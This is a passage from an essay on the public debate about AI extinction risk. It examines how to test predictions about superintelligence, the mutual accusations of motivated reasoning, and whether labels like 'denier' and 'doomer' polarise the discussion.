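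Whether a prediction is testable also depends on who disputes it. Two engineers may agree that a bridge will carry cars safely but disagree about whether it will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. Years of cars crossing the bridge won't favour either engineer, because both expected the cars to cross safely. Someone who expected AI to become highly capable and someone who thought that impossible made different predictions, and the evidence so far favours the first. But two people who both expect superintelligence, and disagree only about whether it will kill us, may make the same predictions until it exists. Barnett and his co-founders reasonably ask for a theory that also predicts how weaker systems will behave, so that people can test it while mistakes are survivable.

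They call the book's method closer to theology than science, because it reasons at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist and offers a choice between salvation and extinction. But they also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, and most of their essay addresses the book's argument. They claim, for instance, that training an AI is more like raising a child than like biological evolution, so its makers can predict its values better than Yudkowsky and Soares think. People can debate whether this is true without discussing anybody's need for an apocalypse.

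Some readers of the essay still began with motives, distrusting it because Mechanize stands to make money from AI. Others answered that people who warn about AI for a living would lose donors if they stopped. Barnett said that he had formed his views before he was in a position to profit much from them. This reply is useful because others can check the dates. It doesn't rule out every motive, since he could have started the company because he was already attached to his views, but it counts against the simplest version of the charge.

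### Why symmetry isn't a draw

Even when both sides can accuse each other of wishful thinking, the accusations are worth examining, because two people can each have a motive without being equally biased. In the argument over smoking, tobacco companies made money from doubt, while health researchers gained grants and reputations from alarm. But smoking did cause cancer, and a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described doubt as "our product". The evidence about the disease and the company's conduct supported the accusation against the tobacco industry much better than the one against the researchers.

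The two accusations about AI need the same separate examination.

| Condition | "He dismisses AI because he dreads it" | "She worries about AI because it makes her important" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the person made a mistake? | Yes, if he says that AI has never solved a hard problem. Not if he puts extinction at one in a thousand | Yes, if she says that extinction is certain. Not if she puts it at one in ten |
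| How would the motive produce it? | Disbelief relieves dread. Experiments have found small effects of this kind when evidence is unclear, though not yet for AI | The belief brings purpose and standing in a group. It also brings dread, which is a reason to reject it |
| What would count against it? | He feels calmer and dismisses AI as firmly as before | She loses her role and standing and stays as worried as before |

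The dread explanation has more experimental support than the significance explanation. A wish for importance might explain the views of some people who work on the problem, but it can hardly explain why half the public finds the danger likely. Many people who worry have no part in that work, and a plumber who tells a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity gets no followers or research grant for saying so.

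Even people who work on AI risk may have stronger motives to believe the risk is low than to believe it is high. Many of them love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases and let their families live longer, so they would welcome the conclusion that AI is safe enough to build now. An accuser who mentions only their desire for status has picked the motive that suits his argument. Those who call sceptics frightened are just as selective if they forget that a frightened person might also exaggerate the danger.

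The answers can also differ from person to person. Someone could show that Owen's dismissal comes from dread without learning anything about LeCun's motives, just as we can't infer Yampolskiy's motives from one worried programmer's desire to feel important.

### What the word does to an argument

Stevens warns that if "denialism" becomes the subject of debate, people will split into hostile camps and stop cooperating on AI's real dangers. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but experiments on other disputes make it plausible. The psychologists Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin reported in 2008 that people tend to see those who disagree with them as biased. When Kennedy and Pronin led participants to think that an opponent was biased, the participants favoured a more combative response, which shows that the perception was a cause of the conflict.

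The combative response then confirms the other side's suspicions. Kennedy and Pronin found that people who responded combatively struck others as more biased and less deserving of cooperation. If Nina tells Owen that he is in denial, he may conclude that she has joined a cult and stop listening. She will then take his refusal to listen as further proof of denial, although her accusation helped cause it.

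People who study climate change have argued about this for years. In 2010, a team led by William Anderegg published a comparison of climate researchers who were convinced that humans were warming the planet with those who weren't. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff replied with a letter about the words "denier", "sceptic" and "contrarian". They argued that each word covers people with very different views, and that using the words indiscriminately would polarise the debate further. They also thought the language of denialism brought in a moralising tone that scientists should avoid.

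Others thought the politer word, "sceptic", was misleading. In 2014, dozens of scientists and writers associated with the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, an American group that investigates dubious claims, asked journalists to stop using it for people who rejected climate science without examining it properly, because in their view a sceptic follows the evidence. The following year, the Associated Press told its journalists to avoid both "sceptic" and "denier". It accepted the complaint about "sceptic", and noted that people who reject climate science find "denier" offensive because it recalls Holocaust denial. It recommended "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science".

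The case for calling people "deniers" is weaker with AI than with climate change, because there is no comparable agreement about AI's future. The word also blurs the difference between a union organiser who opposes automation and a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. "Doomer" has the same problem, since it covers both a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster and someone who is sure that everyone will die.

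People can avoid these words and still mention bias. Motivated reasoning is common, and it is sometimes the true explanation. But an accusation of bias probably does less harm if the accuser deals with the evidence first and admits that her own side has motives too. Nina could start by showing Owen a system writing a program and asking what he makes of it. If he says that it doesn't count, she can ask what would count.
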